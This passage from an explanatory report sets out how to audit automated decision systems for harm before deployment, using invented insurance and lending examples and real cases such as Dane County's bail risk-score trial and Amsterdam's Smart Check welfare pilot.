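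An audit usually needs more than one indicator. *Auditing as policy* (O'Neil, 2023) gives the example of a hiring tool that scores candidates and sorts them into low, medium and high tiers, from which managers choose people to interview. An auditor worried about gender bias could compare average scores, the share of women and men in each tier, or the share who get interviews. The interview figure is closest to what candidates care about, and managers could interview far fewer women even if average scores were equal.

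### Two ways to build the list

O'Neil's consultancy uses a table called the Ethical Matrix. Each row is a group with a stake in the system, and a group gets separate rows if its members have different concerns. The auditor describes the system in plain language and asks representatives of each group how it could fail them, how that would hurt them, and how it could benefit them. The answers become the columns. ORCAA's article uses the example of a payments company whose software blocks suspicious transactions and freezes the customer's account. In simplified form, the matrix looks like this:

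| | The system blocks a legitimate payment | The system misses a fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customers | A major problem | Indifferent |
| The company | A moderate worry: lost business and complaints | A direct loss |

The auditor then colours each cell according to how likely the harm is, how many people it would hurt and how badly. Red means serious harm or the breach of a hard constraint such as a law, yellow means a lesser concern, and green means no concern. In the HireVue audit, the participants also looked for any concern that would be a "dealbreaker" for one of the groups.

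The same software can need a different matrix in another setting. O'Neil gives the example of a diabetes risk score, which a doctor might use to keep a patient well and an employer might use as a reason not to hire someone. She concedes that the method suits a narrow use, such as hiring, much better than a general product like ChatGPT, which she considers impossible to audit comprehensively.

The matrix's weak point is the choice of rows. ORCAA's article sketches a matrix for Tessa with rows for visitors to the website, visitors with eating disorders, the association, the developer, and practitioners who treat eating disorders. The five employees who lost their jobs have no row, although the article mentions them a few lines earlier. The matrix also starts from the system's intended use, so it is a poor tool for questioning that use. The first question of the power test helps with this.

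IFOW instead starts from a fixed list, the ten dimensions of its *Good Work Charter*, which include access to work, fair pay, dignity, autonomy, wellbeing and learning. An employer checks a planned system against each. IFOW's *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2023) turns the list into a procedure. According to IFOW's case study of the procedure, the employer first questions the supplier and records its own design choices, then decides whether the risks justify a full assessment. In a full assessment, the employer involves the workforce, forecasts the risks, plans how to reduce them and sets up monitoring. IFOW also recommends a permanent workplace forum where staff can challenge the system. *GWAIA* (Thomas, 2024) gives guidance on using the procedure in collective bargaining, with a companion guide for union representatives.

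The employer runs IFOW's procedure, so by itself it is an impact assessment in the sense used here, not an outcome audit. An auditor can still use its list of fixed dimensions, which prompts questions about dignity or learning that nobody in an interview might raise. Open interviews can also reveal harms that no list contains, such as those to people who opt out. An auditor of a claims tool could use IFOW's list for the claims staff and the matrix for everyone else, then ask both groups what is missing.

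### A worked example

In an invented example, an insurer receives 8,000 valid claims a year, and its staff wrongly deny 240 of them. Half of these claimants appeal successfully, which leaves 120 with a lasting loss.

The insurer is considering a tool that would wrongly deny only 200 people. But the tool's notices give vaguer reasons than the staff's letters and are harder to contest, so only 20% of the wrongful denials, or 40, would be corrected. That leaves 160 people with a lasting loss.

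| | Staff | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Wrongly denied | 240 | 200 |
| Share of valid claims paid at first | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Corrected on appeal | 120 (50%) | 40 (20%) |
| Lasting denials | 120 | 160 |
| Loss at $1,500 a claim | $180,000 | $240,000 |

The tool raises accuracy by half a percentage point but increases the lasting loss by a third. It makes 200 wrongful denials, while the staff leave 120 lasting ones. The tool therefore leaves fewer lasting denials than the staff only if the insurer corrects more than 40% of the tool's wrongful denials.

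Correcting 40% of wrongful denials may be a demanding standard. Medicare Advantage appeals reversed about 9% of all denials in 2024. Even if every reversal corrected a wrongful denial, appeals met that standard only if no more than about 23% of all denials were wrongful.

The calculation has so far treated a corrected denial as harmless, although appeals take time and money. Suppose each successful appeal costs *x* dollars. The staff's total becomes $180,000 + 120*x* and the tool's becomes $240,000 + 40*x*. These are equal at *x* = $750, or half the value of a claim. Above that, the tool has the lower total because fewer people appeal successfully. A cost that high is plausible, since *Variation in medical claim denials* cites a study in which appeals cost roughly half the denied revenue. However, that study concerned healthcare providers, whose costs may differ from a patient's. The calculation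 also leaves out the cost of failed appeals. An auditor would have to measure both patients' costs and the cost of failed appeals before recommending either option. The example also omits invalid claims that the insurer pays by mistake, which need to be counted separately.

Suppose the insurer rewrites the notices and corrects 50% of the tool's wrongful denials. Only 100 lasting denials remain, fewer than the staff's 120, and the total loss falls to $150,000. The tool now seems to pass. But suppose also that 2,000 of the claims come from people who rarely appeal in writing, perhaps because they have little time or read English poorly. The staff used to telephone these claimants, but the tool sends them a letter.

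| | Other claimants (6,000 claims) | People who rarely appeal (2,000 claims) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff: wrongly denied | 180 | 60 | 240 |
| Staff: lasting denials | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Tool: wrongly denied | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Tool: corrected on appeal | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Tool: lasting denials | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Lasting denials fall by 39% for most claimants but rise by 50% for the people who rarely appeal. Comparing the tool's error rates would not reveal this difference, because the tool wrongly denies 2.5% of valid claims in both groups and the difference arises entirely after the decision.

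Real claimants differ in this way, though researchers disagree about the details. According to UMass Amherst, patients with household incomes below $50,000 are less likely than richer patients to contest a denial, and less likely to succeed when they do. OR Manager (2025) puts the success rates in that study at about 48% for low-income households and 52% for those above $100,000, so most of the disadvantage may come from appealing less often. It also reports that minority patients contested fewer denials but won more often. In the Center for Health Journalism's *Health insurers deny care across the board*, a researcher describes other data in which minority patients were less likely to win. Because the evidence conflicts, the auditor should measure appeals among the deployer's own customers.

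### The general formula

For each group of people, multiply the number of cases by the probability of lasting harm and by its severity. Add up the groups, then subtract the same sum for the baseline:

Δ*H* = Σ *n* · *p*₁ · *s*₁ − Σ *n* · *p*₀ · *s*₀

Here *n* is the number of cases in a group, *p* the probability of harm and *s* its severity. The subscript 1 stands for the system in use and 0 for the baseline, and each sum runs over all groups. A positive Δ*H* means the system adds harm.

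In the first version of the example, the tool's probability of lasting harm is 0.025 × 0.8 = 0.02, and the staff's is 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015. With 8,000 claims at $1,500 each, Δ*H* is $240,000 − $180,000 = $60,000 a year.

Severity can vary between groups, since a $1,500 loss that inconveniences one family can make another miss a rent payment. The number of cases can also change if a tool discourages some people from applying. The auditor then needs a separate *n* for each side of the comparison and must count the people who stayed away, because the system will seem less harmful if discouraged applicants are left out.

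### Unlike harms and hidden losers

Critics can object that different kinds of harm have no common scale. There is no agreed rate for trading a missed week of nursing care against a faster payment, and converting both to dollars can hide a moral judgement.

The objection is sound, but an auditor can avoid most of the problem by reporting lasting denials, dollars, hours of waiting and injuries separately, each in its own unit. If one option is better on every measure, there is no need to convert between units. If it is better on some and worse on others, the auditor can state the trade-off and leave the judgement to others. Suppose the tool in the first version of the example also pays each of the 8,000 claimants three days sooner. It then saves 24,000 days of waiting and adds 40 lasting denials. Anyone who approves it should have to state that they accept one more lasting denial for every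 600 days saved.

A total can also hide who is hurt, as in the second version of the example. Reporting each group separately shows the loss but does not prevent it, because a deployer can still point to the better total. To prevent it, the audit needs limits that no benefit elsewhere can offset. It might require, for example, that no group's rate of lasting denials rise above its present level. Fairwork, a research project that rates working conditions, uses thresholds of this kind, including pay of at least the local minimum wage and due process in decisions that affect workers.

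A limit on rare, grave harms has to be a rate, usually set relative to the baseline, because a rule that a medical tool may never contribute to a death would exclude every tool, and doctors as well. Absolute limits work better for things a deployer fully controls, such as whether a human reviews every dismissal.

Both objections are stronger when a report gives single figures, which look more certain than they are. Suppose the auditor thinks the tool will wrongly deny between 180 and 220 claims and that the insurer will correct between 15% and 45% of them. Lasting denials could then be anywhere from 99 to 187, a range that includes the baseline of 120. Varying one estimate at a time shows what to investigate next. With correction fixed at 20%, lasting denials stay between 144 and 176, so the tool does worse than the baseline across the whole range of wrongful denials. With wrongful denials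 fixed at 200, lasting denials run from 110 to 170, so whether the tool does better than the baseline depends on the correction rate, and another month of accuracy testing would be of little use.

### From results to a decision

An audit can support four decisions. The deployer can go ahead if even the unfavourable end of the estimated range is better than the baseline and no group crosses a limit. The deployer should change the system or the surrounding procedure if the harm comes from something they can alter, such as an unclear notice. A pilot makes sense if the range includes the baseline, the deployer can undo any harm in time, and the pilot will measure the figure the decision depends on. The deployer should stop if the system crosses a limit and no affordable change would prevent that.

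In the example, the original tool needs to be changed because its notices cause the harm. The version with better notices does better than the baseline overall but still fails a limit that protects each group. The insurer could call the people who rarely appeal, as its staff used to do, and then pilot the tool on a small share of claims while counting corrections in each group.

Before ORCAA's audit, HireVue already had a written rule against releasing an assessment if pass rates differed between demographic groups by a margin that was both large and statistically significant. If the evidence was inconclusive, HireVue would recommend that clients not use the assessment to disqualify candidates, and would gather more data or try to reduce the difference. This recommendation is useful because it restricts a doubtful assessment to uses where an error does candidates less harm. However, HireVue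 wrote the rule itself, and the rule covers only one harm, unequal pass rates between demographic groups.

Crossing a threshold can also trigger an inquiry. Under a draft Colorado regulation that ORCAA helped to prepare, life insurers would test whether applicants of different races face different denial rates or prices. Insurers would have to investigate any substantial and statistically significant difference, and possibly fix it. *Algorithm Audits* (2025), ORCAA's slides for the California State Assembly, distinguishes warning levels from intervention levels, and absolute limits from relative ones. A relative limit is weak where everyone performs badly. For example, a company whose gender pay gap is no worse than the industry average would pass even if the whole industry underpays women.

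Someone should set the level before the results arrive, or the deployer can choose one that the system happens to meet. Where a law or regulator has fixed a minimum, the auditor applies it. Choosing a level above that minimum involves values and knowledge of the field. In Colorado, according to ORCAA, it was up to life insurance experts, not data scientists, to decide which factors may legitimately explain a difference in price.

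Auditors have no mandate to choose the threshold, and one who did would be setting policy. They can record who set it and why, and report how the result would change at other levels. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that affected communities should be able to influence a system's objectives before deployment, and the same reasoning applies to how much harm they will have to bear. The insurer in the example should not set the threshold alone, since it keeps an extra $60,000 a year if it accepts the original tool.

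## How can outcomes be estimated before a system is in use?

The insurer's choice in the last example depended on how many valid claims the tool would wrongly deny and how many of those denials would be corrected on appeal. Neither number can be known before launch, but an auditor can estimate such numbers in six ways. The table lists them roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest, though a careful replay of past cases can be stronger evidence than a pilot that ended too soon.

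| Method | What the auditor observes | What the auditor has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Estimates from informed people | They can foresee how others will behave |
| Replay | The software's output on past cases, and some of the outcomes | The missing outcomes resemble the recorded ones |
| Reweighting | The same, plus how likely each past decision was | The records contain every reason that mattered |
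| Simulation | The results of a model of the whole process | The model's rules of behaviour are right |
| Silent trial | Output on live cases, and what staff decide without seeing it | Seeing the output would change little |
| Randomised pilot | Decisions and outcomes with and without the system | Wider use will resemble the pilot |

### Asking people who know the work

When there are no records from which to estimate a quantity, the auditor asks claims handlers, claimants' advisers and people who have run similar systems elsewhere. Each gives a low, a high and a best estimate of, for example, the share of wrong denials that a reviewer with ten minutes per case will catch. They first answer separately, so that nobody follows the most senior person, then read one another's reasons and revise their estimates. The auditor can add a few questions with known answers, such as last year's appeal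 rate, and give less weight to the estimates of people who get them badly wrong.

Asking people to predict a system's outcomes is quick, and it can cover harms that no database records. When the predictions are wrong, they are usually too optimistic, especially if they come from the people who chose the system. In 2017, Dane County in Wisconsin introduced a risk score at bail hearings, hoping for less crime, fewer missed court dates, fewer days in jail and smaller racial disparities. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found no significant change in any of these outcomes.

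### Replaying past cases

In a replay, the auditor runs the finished software on closed cases, compares its recommendations with what staff decided, and looks up how each case turned out. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that this works for software because it will produce a recommendation for any closed case. But once a person, such as a loan officer, has decided with the software's advice, nobody can find out what they would have decided without it.

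The cases should come from the deployer, because results from elsewhere may not apply to the deployer's setting. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used hospital system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers checked the system, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and still raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

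Even data on the right cases usually lack some outcomes. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether defendants return for trial only if it releases them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this the selective labels problem. Earlier human decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe, and the observed cases are not a random sample. Outcomes can be missing for most cases. In 2012 the online lender LendingClub issued 53,367 loans and rejected 337,277 applications (Mansouri, 2026, *Hidden Tails*), so repayment records exist for about one application in seven.

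D'Amour encountered the problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. If the software would have rejected someone the loan officers had approved, the records showed whether that person repaid. But there was no repayment data for people the software would have approved and the officers had rejected, because they never received loans.

In an invented example, loan officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 48 of the borrowers (8%) default. A new tool would approve 550 of those borrowers, 30 of whom defaulted, and another 70 applicants whom the officers refused and whose outcomes are therefore unknown. The tool's default rate would be 4.8% (30 in 620) if all 70 repaid and 16.1% (100 in 620) if all 70 defaulted. The officers' 8% lies within that range, so the replay can't show whether the tool would do better. Ten times as many records in the same proportions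 would give the same range.

Some measures don't have this gap. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that an auditor can directly estimate the share of each group that the software would approve, because that share does not depend on repayment.

### Reweighting past decisions

If past decisions were partly random, an auditor can use them to estimate what would have happened under different decisions. Suppose that 100 similar applicants each had a 20% chance of getting a loan, perhaps because they were randomly assigned to loan officers and one officer in five was lenient. Twenty got loans, and four of them defaulted. Each borrower represents five applicants (1/0.2 = 5), so the auditor counts each default five times and estimates that 20 people would have defaulted if the lender had approved all 100.

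The weights matter most when a lender has approved groups at different rates. The example can be extended with 100 safer applicants, each with an 80% chance of approval. Eighty got loans and four defaulted. Each of these defaults counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, so the estimate is five defaults if all 100 had received loans. Across both groups, 8 of the 100 actual borrowers defaulted, but the estimate for all 200 applicants is 25, or 12.5%. A lender that used the 8% rate to forecast the results of a more generous tool would expect too few defaults and could lose a lot of money.

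In general, if π is a person's past chance of approval and *Y* is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, the estimated default rate for all *n* applicants is

(1/*n*) Σ *Y*/π,

where the sum runs over the people who got loans. To evaluate a new rule that would approve only some applicants, the auditor restricts both the sum and *n* to those people. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation, and Liu and colleagues recommend it as a way to estimate effects before deployment.

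The method assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both approval and repayment. If officers turned away applicants who seemed evasive in person, the 80 people refused in the first group were riskier than the 20 borrowers, and the true figure is above 20. It also assumes that everyone had some chance of approval. If the lender never lent to people without a bank account, for example, there are no such borrowers to reweight and no estimate is possible for them. Very small chances make the estimate unreliable, since at 1% a single default counts as 100. Even in the first group, two fewer defaults would have halved the estimate.

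When software or a fixed rule made the earlier decisions, people with a given record often had no chance of a different decision. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* that a score is usually a fixed function of the recorded facts, so two people with identical records get the same score. If a cut-off determined who got a loan, the auditor can still compare people just above it with people just below, but the result holds only near the cut-off.

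An auditor who suspects unrecorded reasons can state how strong they might be. Mansouri limits how far the odds of a bad outcome may differ between observed and hidden cases with the same recorded characteristics. In the first group, 20% of borrowers defaulted, or odds of one to four. If the refused applicants' odds could be from half to twice that, between 11% and 33% of them would have defaulted. The estimate for all 100 applicants is then between about 13 and 31 defaults.

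Collecting new outcomes would narrow this range, but adding more records of the same kind would not. Mansouri hid known loan repayments and then recovered about 16% of them. Recovering the cases that mattered most removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity, compared with 16% when cases were chosen at random. Recovering outcomes helps when they exist somewhere, as when a hospital's former patients have fallen ill and gone elsewhere for treatment. A refused loan applicant has no repayment record, and a lender can create one only by making a loan.

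### Simulation, and systems that change what they predict

Replay and reweighting assume a fixed population, but people change their behavior in response to the systems used to assess them. Applicants learn which answers raise a score, and some change their answers without changing anything else. A system's predictions can also affect the outcomes being predicted. If a lender raises someone's interest rate because a model predicts default, the higher payments make default more likely.

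In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions performative when they influence the outcomes they predict. Past data come from the population under the old procedure, but a deployer needs to know the system's average loss on the population that results from using it. That population depends on the system's settings and does not exist until someone uses the system. Repeated retraining on fresh data can settle at a stable point, where the system is the best available predictor for the population it has helped to create. Other settings might still give a lower loss, and a system that predicts hardship accurately may be causing some of it.

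Selective labels make this worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple case in which the system accepts only people who go on to have good outcomes. Retraining on their records pushes the model to its most extreme permitted setting, because the data contain no failures to offset the successes.

To forecast such effects, the auditor can build a simulation that starts from a population modelled on real records. The auditor writes rules for how the software scores people, how staff use the scores, how people respond, and how the results enter the next round of data. The auditor then runs the simulation for several simulated years, with and without the system.

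In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) used a mathematical model and credit-score data to study how one round of lending affects people's credit scores when the lender adopts a fairness rule, such as approving the same share of applicants from each of two groups. They found that such a rule can lower a group's average score in cases where a lender seeking only profit would not have lowered it.

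As an example with invented numbers, suppose that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 150. The expected change for a borrower who repays with probability *p* is 75*p* − 150(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above two-thirds. Suppose also that the lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. Without outside constraints, it lends only to people with a *p* above 80%, whose scores rise on average.

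Now a rule requires equal approval rates, and the lender meets it by approving 100 people in the poorer group who each have a 60% chance of repaying. Sixty repay and gain 75 points each, while 40 default and lose 150 each, an average loss of 15 points. The approval rates are equal on the day of the decision, but fewer people in that group will qualify next year. The same rule would have helped people with a 70% chance of repaying, whose scores would rise by 7.5 points on average, even though the approval rates would look the same.

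Simulation's weakness is that its results depend on assumed rules. If a default lowered a borrower's credit score by 75 points, the same 100 loans would raise scores by 15 points on average. Simulated people can also behave differently from real ones, as the simulated patients in the chatbot experiment did. Simulation is most useful for finding out which assumptions change the results.

### Silent trials

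In a silent trial, the deployer runs the software on live cases but hides its output from staff. The auditor later compares that output with the staff's decisions and with what happened to the people concerned.

A silent trial improves on a replay because the data arrive as they would in practice, with missing fields, late documents and unreadable scans. It also avoids a problem with old records, which often contain details that someone added after the decision and can make software look better than it is. The trial shows how many alerts staff would receive per shift and how often they would disagree with the software, and it measures the current baseline over the same period.

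Nobody loses a loan or a benefit because of a system in a silent trial, but the trial can create a duty to act. If the software correctly flags a patient as in danger and nobody checks, the hospital will have to explain why. The auditor and the deployer should agree before the trial on which outputs, if any, someone will check immediately.

The trial still has the problem of selective labels, because staff make every decision. The auditor can reduce it by giving a sample of the disagreements to independent experts, who decide each case without knowing which answer came from the software and which from staff. A larger limitation is that the trial measures how often software and staff disagree, but not how those disagreements would be resolved in use. If they disagree on 30% of cases, the system's effect depends almost entirely on how often staff would defer to the software.

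### Why human use has to be tested

Staff may ignore the software. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which researchers randomly chose which employment caseworkers could see a tool's recommendations for jobseekers. The caseworkers who could see the recommendations largely disregarded them.

Staff may also follow the software more readily for some people than for others. In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and to justify departures from it. A study that Liu and colleagues summarise found that judges became more lenient overall, but White defendants gained more than Black defendants at the same risk level. In the short term, White defendants gained 30% more if rated low-risk and 62% more if rated moderate-risk.

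Even the order of steps on a screen can affect people's decisions. In the legal judgement experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants who received wrong advice from an AI system were more accurate if they had recorded their own view first. An auditor can run small experiments like these with the deployer's staff and invented cases, before any real person is affected. But staff who know that a case is invented may take more or less care than they would with a real one.

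### A randomised test of a risk score

Randomised pilots avoid most of these problems, because real staff use the system on real cases chosen at random. Dane County's trial is among the best documented. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that uses a person's age and criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A local formula turns the ratings into a recommendation about bail.

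*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated the score for every case. The judge received a printout of the score and the recommendation only for even-numbered cases, and was free to ignore it.

In early data on 1,891 people, the judge required no cash bail from 705 of 943 people (74.8%) without the score and from 705 of 948 (74.4%) with it. The score had almost no average effect, although there were hints that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom it rated as risky.

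Although the totals were nearly identical, some decisions changed. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed the same cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and found that the judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but the judge's decisions did not become more accurate. Following the recommendation automatically would have been worse, largely because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

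The researchers could compare accuracy despite selective labels because randomisation makes the two groups alike. About the same number of people in each would have reoffended if released without cash bail. If the group with the score has ten fewer of these people among those released, it must have about ten more among those given cash bail. The researchers could therefore measure the difference between the two groups' error rates, but not either rate itself. The unknowns do not cancel out in this way for the software acting alone, so the researchers could calculate only a range for that comparison.

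The final results, from Griffin and colleagues, show a clearer effect on decisions. Among people the score rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% avoided cash bail when the score was available and 58% when it was not. Yet 28% of cases with the score and 27% of those without it involved a new crime, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Griffin and colleagues suggest this may be because the score distinguished poorly between high-risk and low-risk people, and because bail would have changed the behavior of only about 5% of people. Technical testing could have found the first problem, but even a perfect score would not have solved the second, which concerns bail rather than software.

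A trial in Utah shows how much a score's effect depends on how judges decide without it. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases in which judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. These judges were much harsher than the score. They set cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases without the score and 46.1% with it, and the share of people who avoided cash bail rose from 18.3% to 23.6%. In Dane County, where the recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge, there was no such rise. An auditor who used either result to forecast the other would have been wrong, even though the score is the same everywhere.

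Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, question the design of the experiment that Imai and his co-authors analysed, because only one judge took part and saw the score in only half of the cases. People like to be consistent, so a judge may disregard information that is available only half the time. The system could then have a larger effect in full use than in the pilot. The effect could also be smaller, if frequent warnings tire staff or staff learn how often the software is wrong. A deployer with many offices could test this by having staff use the system for no cases in some offices, half of the cases in others and every case in the rest.

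Raji, Liu and their co-authors argued in June 2026 that evaluators should measure separately how a system changes decisions and how those decisions change outcomes. In Dane County, for example, separate measurements would help the deployer choose a remedy. If staff ignore a good recommendation, the deployer can change the training or the screen. If the decision itself has little effect on outcomes, better software won't help, and the money may do more good elsewhere.

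### How large a pilot has to be

Suppose an employer now interviews 10% of applicants, and the auditor wants to know whether a tool would reduce that to 8%. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)².

Here *p*₀ is 0.10 and *p*₁ is 0.08. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.1636 / 0.0004, or about 3,200 people per group.

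Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% would take only about 430 applicants per group. But if the auditor is worried about a minority that makes up a tenth of applicants, getting 3,200 of its members into each group takes 32,000 applicants per group. Randomising recruiters instead of applicants also raises the number needed, because decisions by the same recruiter resemble each other. With 50 applicants per recruiter and a correlation of just 0.02 between the results of applicants who share a recruiter, the number nearly doubles.

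A pilot can often show how a system changes decisions but not what follows from them, so the auditor has to estimate the later steps from other evidence. The early Dane County data, with about 945 people per group, were enough to reliably detect only a change of about six percentage points or more in new crimes. A realistic effect would be about 0.3 percentage points, assuming the score changed about 5.6% of decisions and only 5% of people respond to bail. Detecting an effect that small would take about 350,000 people per group.

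Small pilots can also miss serious harm. If 10% of 500 applicants are interviewed under the old procedure and 8% of another 500 under the new tool, the difference is not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 5.5 percentage points to a rise of 1.5, so the tool may have cut applicants' chances of an interview by more than half. An employer could truthfully report no significant difference, so the auditor should report the interval.

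### Does a pilot still come before deployment?

A pilot can harm people just as full deployment can, since an applicant rejected by an experimental system is still rejected. The definition of an outcome audit used here allows a small pilot if nobody has yet decided on wider use, but a deployer can easily claim this falsely. A deployer that has signed a five-year contract and dismissed the staff who did the work has already decided. A deployer can show that it hasn't decided by keeping the old procedure running, giving the pilot an end date and a maximum number of cases, and stating in a written rule which results would stop the project. Some deployers do stop after a pilot, as Amsterdam did with a model for screening welfare applications.

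Waiting for outcomes can also take years. Dane County assigned cases from mid-2017 until the end of 2019, followed people for two years and received its summary of the results in January 2024. Few companies would wait that long, and many would have replaced the software by then. An auditor may have to base the decision on early outcomes, such as denials and overrides, and ask the deployer to keep a comparison group while later outcomes are measured. The audit report should describe this second stage as monitoring after deployment.

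### The ethics of exposing people to a pilot

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can be ethically fraught. People seeking bail, work or benefits can't easily refuse to take part, and a wrong decision harms them as much in a pilot as it would after launch. The usual reply is that launching without a pilot exposes more people, because the system applies to everyone at once. The deployer also learns less, because it has no comparison group. This reply is sound if the deployer would otherwise launch, but it doesn't justify testing a system that replay or a silent trial has already shown to be harmful.

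A pilot is easier to defend if informed people disagree about whether the system will help. In Dane County, Harvard University's ethics board approved the study, and the judge still made the final decision. Someone outside the project should also monitor the results as they arrive and have the power to stop the pilot.

A deployer can tell everyone that a pilot is under way, and how to challenge a decision, without revealing who is in which group. The calculation by Ben-Michael and colleagues assumes that the score affects people only through the judge's decision, and this could fail if arrested people knew their recommendation and behaved differently as a result.

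Sometimes the deployer can bear most of the risk itself. To get the missing repayment records, a lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. The lender would lose money on the defaults, but no applicant would be refused a loan because of the trial. Borrowers who default would still have debts and worse credit scores, so the lender should keep the loans small and, where the law allows, avoid reporting the defaults to credit agencies.

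## How well have advance predictions held up?

Very few automated decision systems have both a published forecast of their effects and a published measurement of their actual effects, so nobody can calculate a general success rate. Independent evaluations of deployed systems are scarce in public employment and welfare, as *Applied and Filtered* notes, and the models that researchers evaluated for Germany's employment service never went into use. The best-documented case is Smart Check, a tool for detecting welfare fraud that Amsterdam began designing in 2019 and tried on real applicants in 2023.

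### What Amsterdam expected

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. They may request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the applicant's home unannounced, and this can delay payments. According to figures from a city adviser, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

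Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated. It projected that the tool would each year keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million. These figures come from an investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, published in English as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

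The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

City staff then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city checked its caseworkers in the same way, which few deployers do, and found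 that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

"Wrongly flagged" can mean several things, and the choice of meaning affects which group appears worse off. The city used the share of everyone in a group whom the model flagged without cause. In one set of figures for the first model, this was 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, the model was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch, so Dutch applicants fared worse by that measure. The city preferred its own measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

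To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to cases in which a non-Western applicant had made serious errors and more weight to cases in which one had done nothing wrong, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap between Western and non-Western nationalities nearly vanished, although the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened on a related measure. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

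Before the results were in, the city published its expectations in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. It wrote that the model treated groups more equally than the current procedure on almost all sensitive characteristics, judged applications better than staff did, and would lead to fewer needless investigations.

### Who approved and who objected

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but in March 2022 they called for an end to the experiment. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, they wrote, so an algorithm that scored everyone was disproportionate. (The city's research website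 later offered the Council's work as an example of citizen participation in openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen participation methods for Artificial Intelligence*, with no mention of this request.)

Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who informally advised the city, objected to the correction itself. He wrote that equal error rates for migrants as a whole could hide unequal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postal codes.

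### What happened in the pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model in mid-2023.

| Forecast | Result in the pilot |
|---|---|
| Fewer applicants flagged | More applicants flagged |
| A larger share of flagged applications with real problems | Barely any change from caseworkers |
| More equal treatment of groups | Women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others |
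| Up to 125 people a year kept out of debt collection, and €2.4 million saved | No result, because the city stopped first |

The excessive number of flags was predictable, because over half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of the people they screened. Lighthouse Reports think the cut-off was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it. Running a silent trial of the final version and counting the flags each week would have revealed the problem before anyone was investigated.

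The reversed bias is harder to explain, and it may be partly noise. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half women and half men, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them overall, for example 88 women and 72 men. Women would then be wrongly flagged 22% more often than men, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large nearly one time in five. The pilot was big enough to show that the promised equality was unproven, but probably too small to establish a new bias against women.

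Accounts also differ on whether the pilot had a proper baseline. In the article republished by the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed the same applications as the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two side by side. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that Smart Check was no better than caseworkers depends on a comparison with an earlier period.

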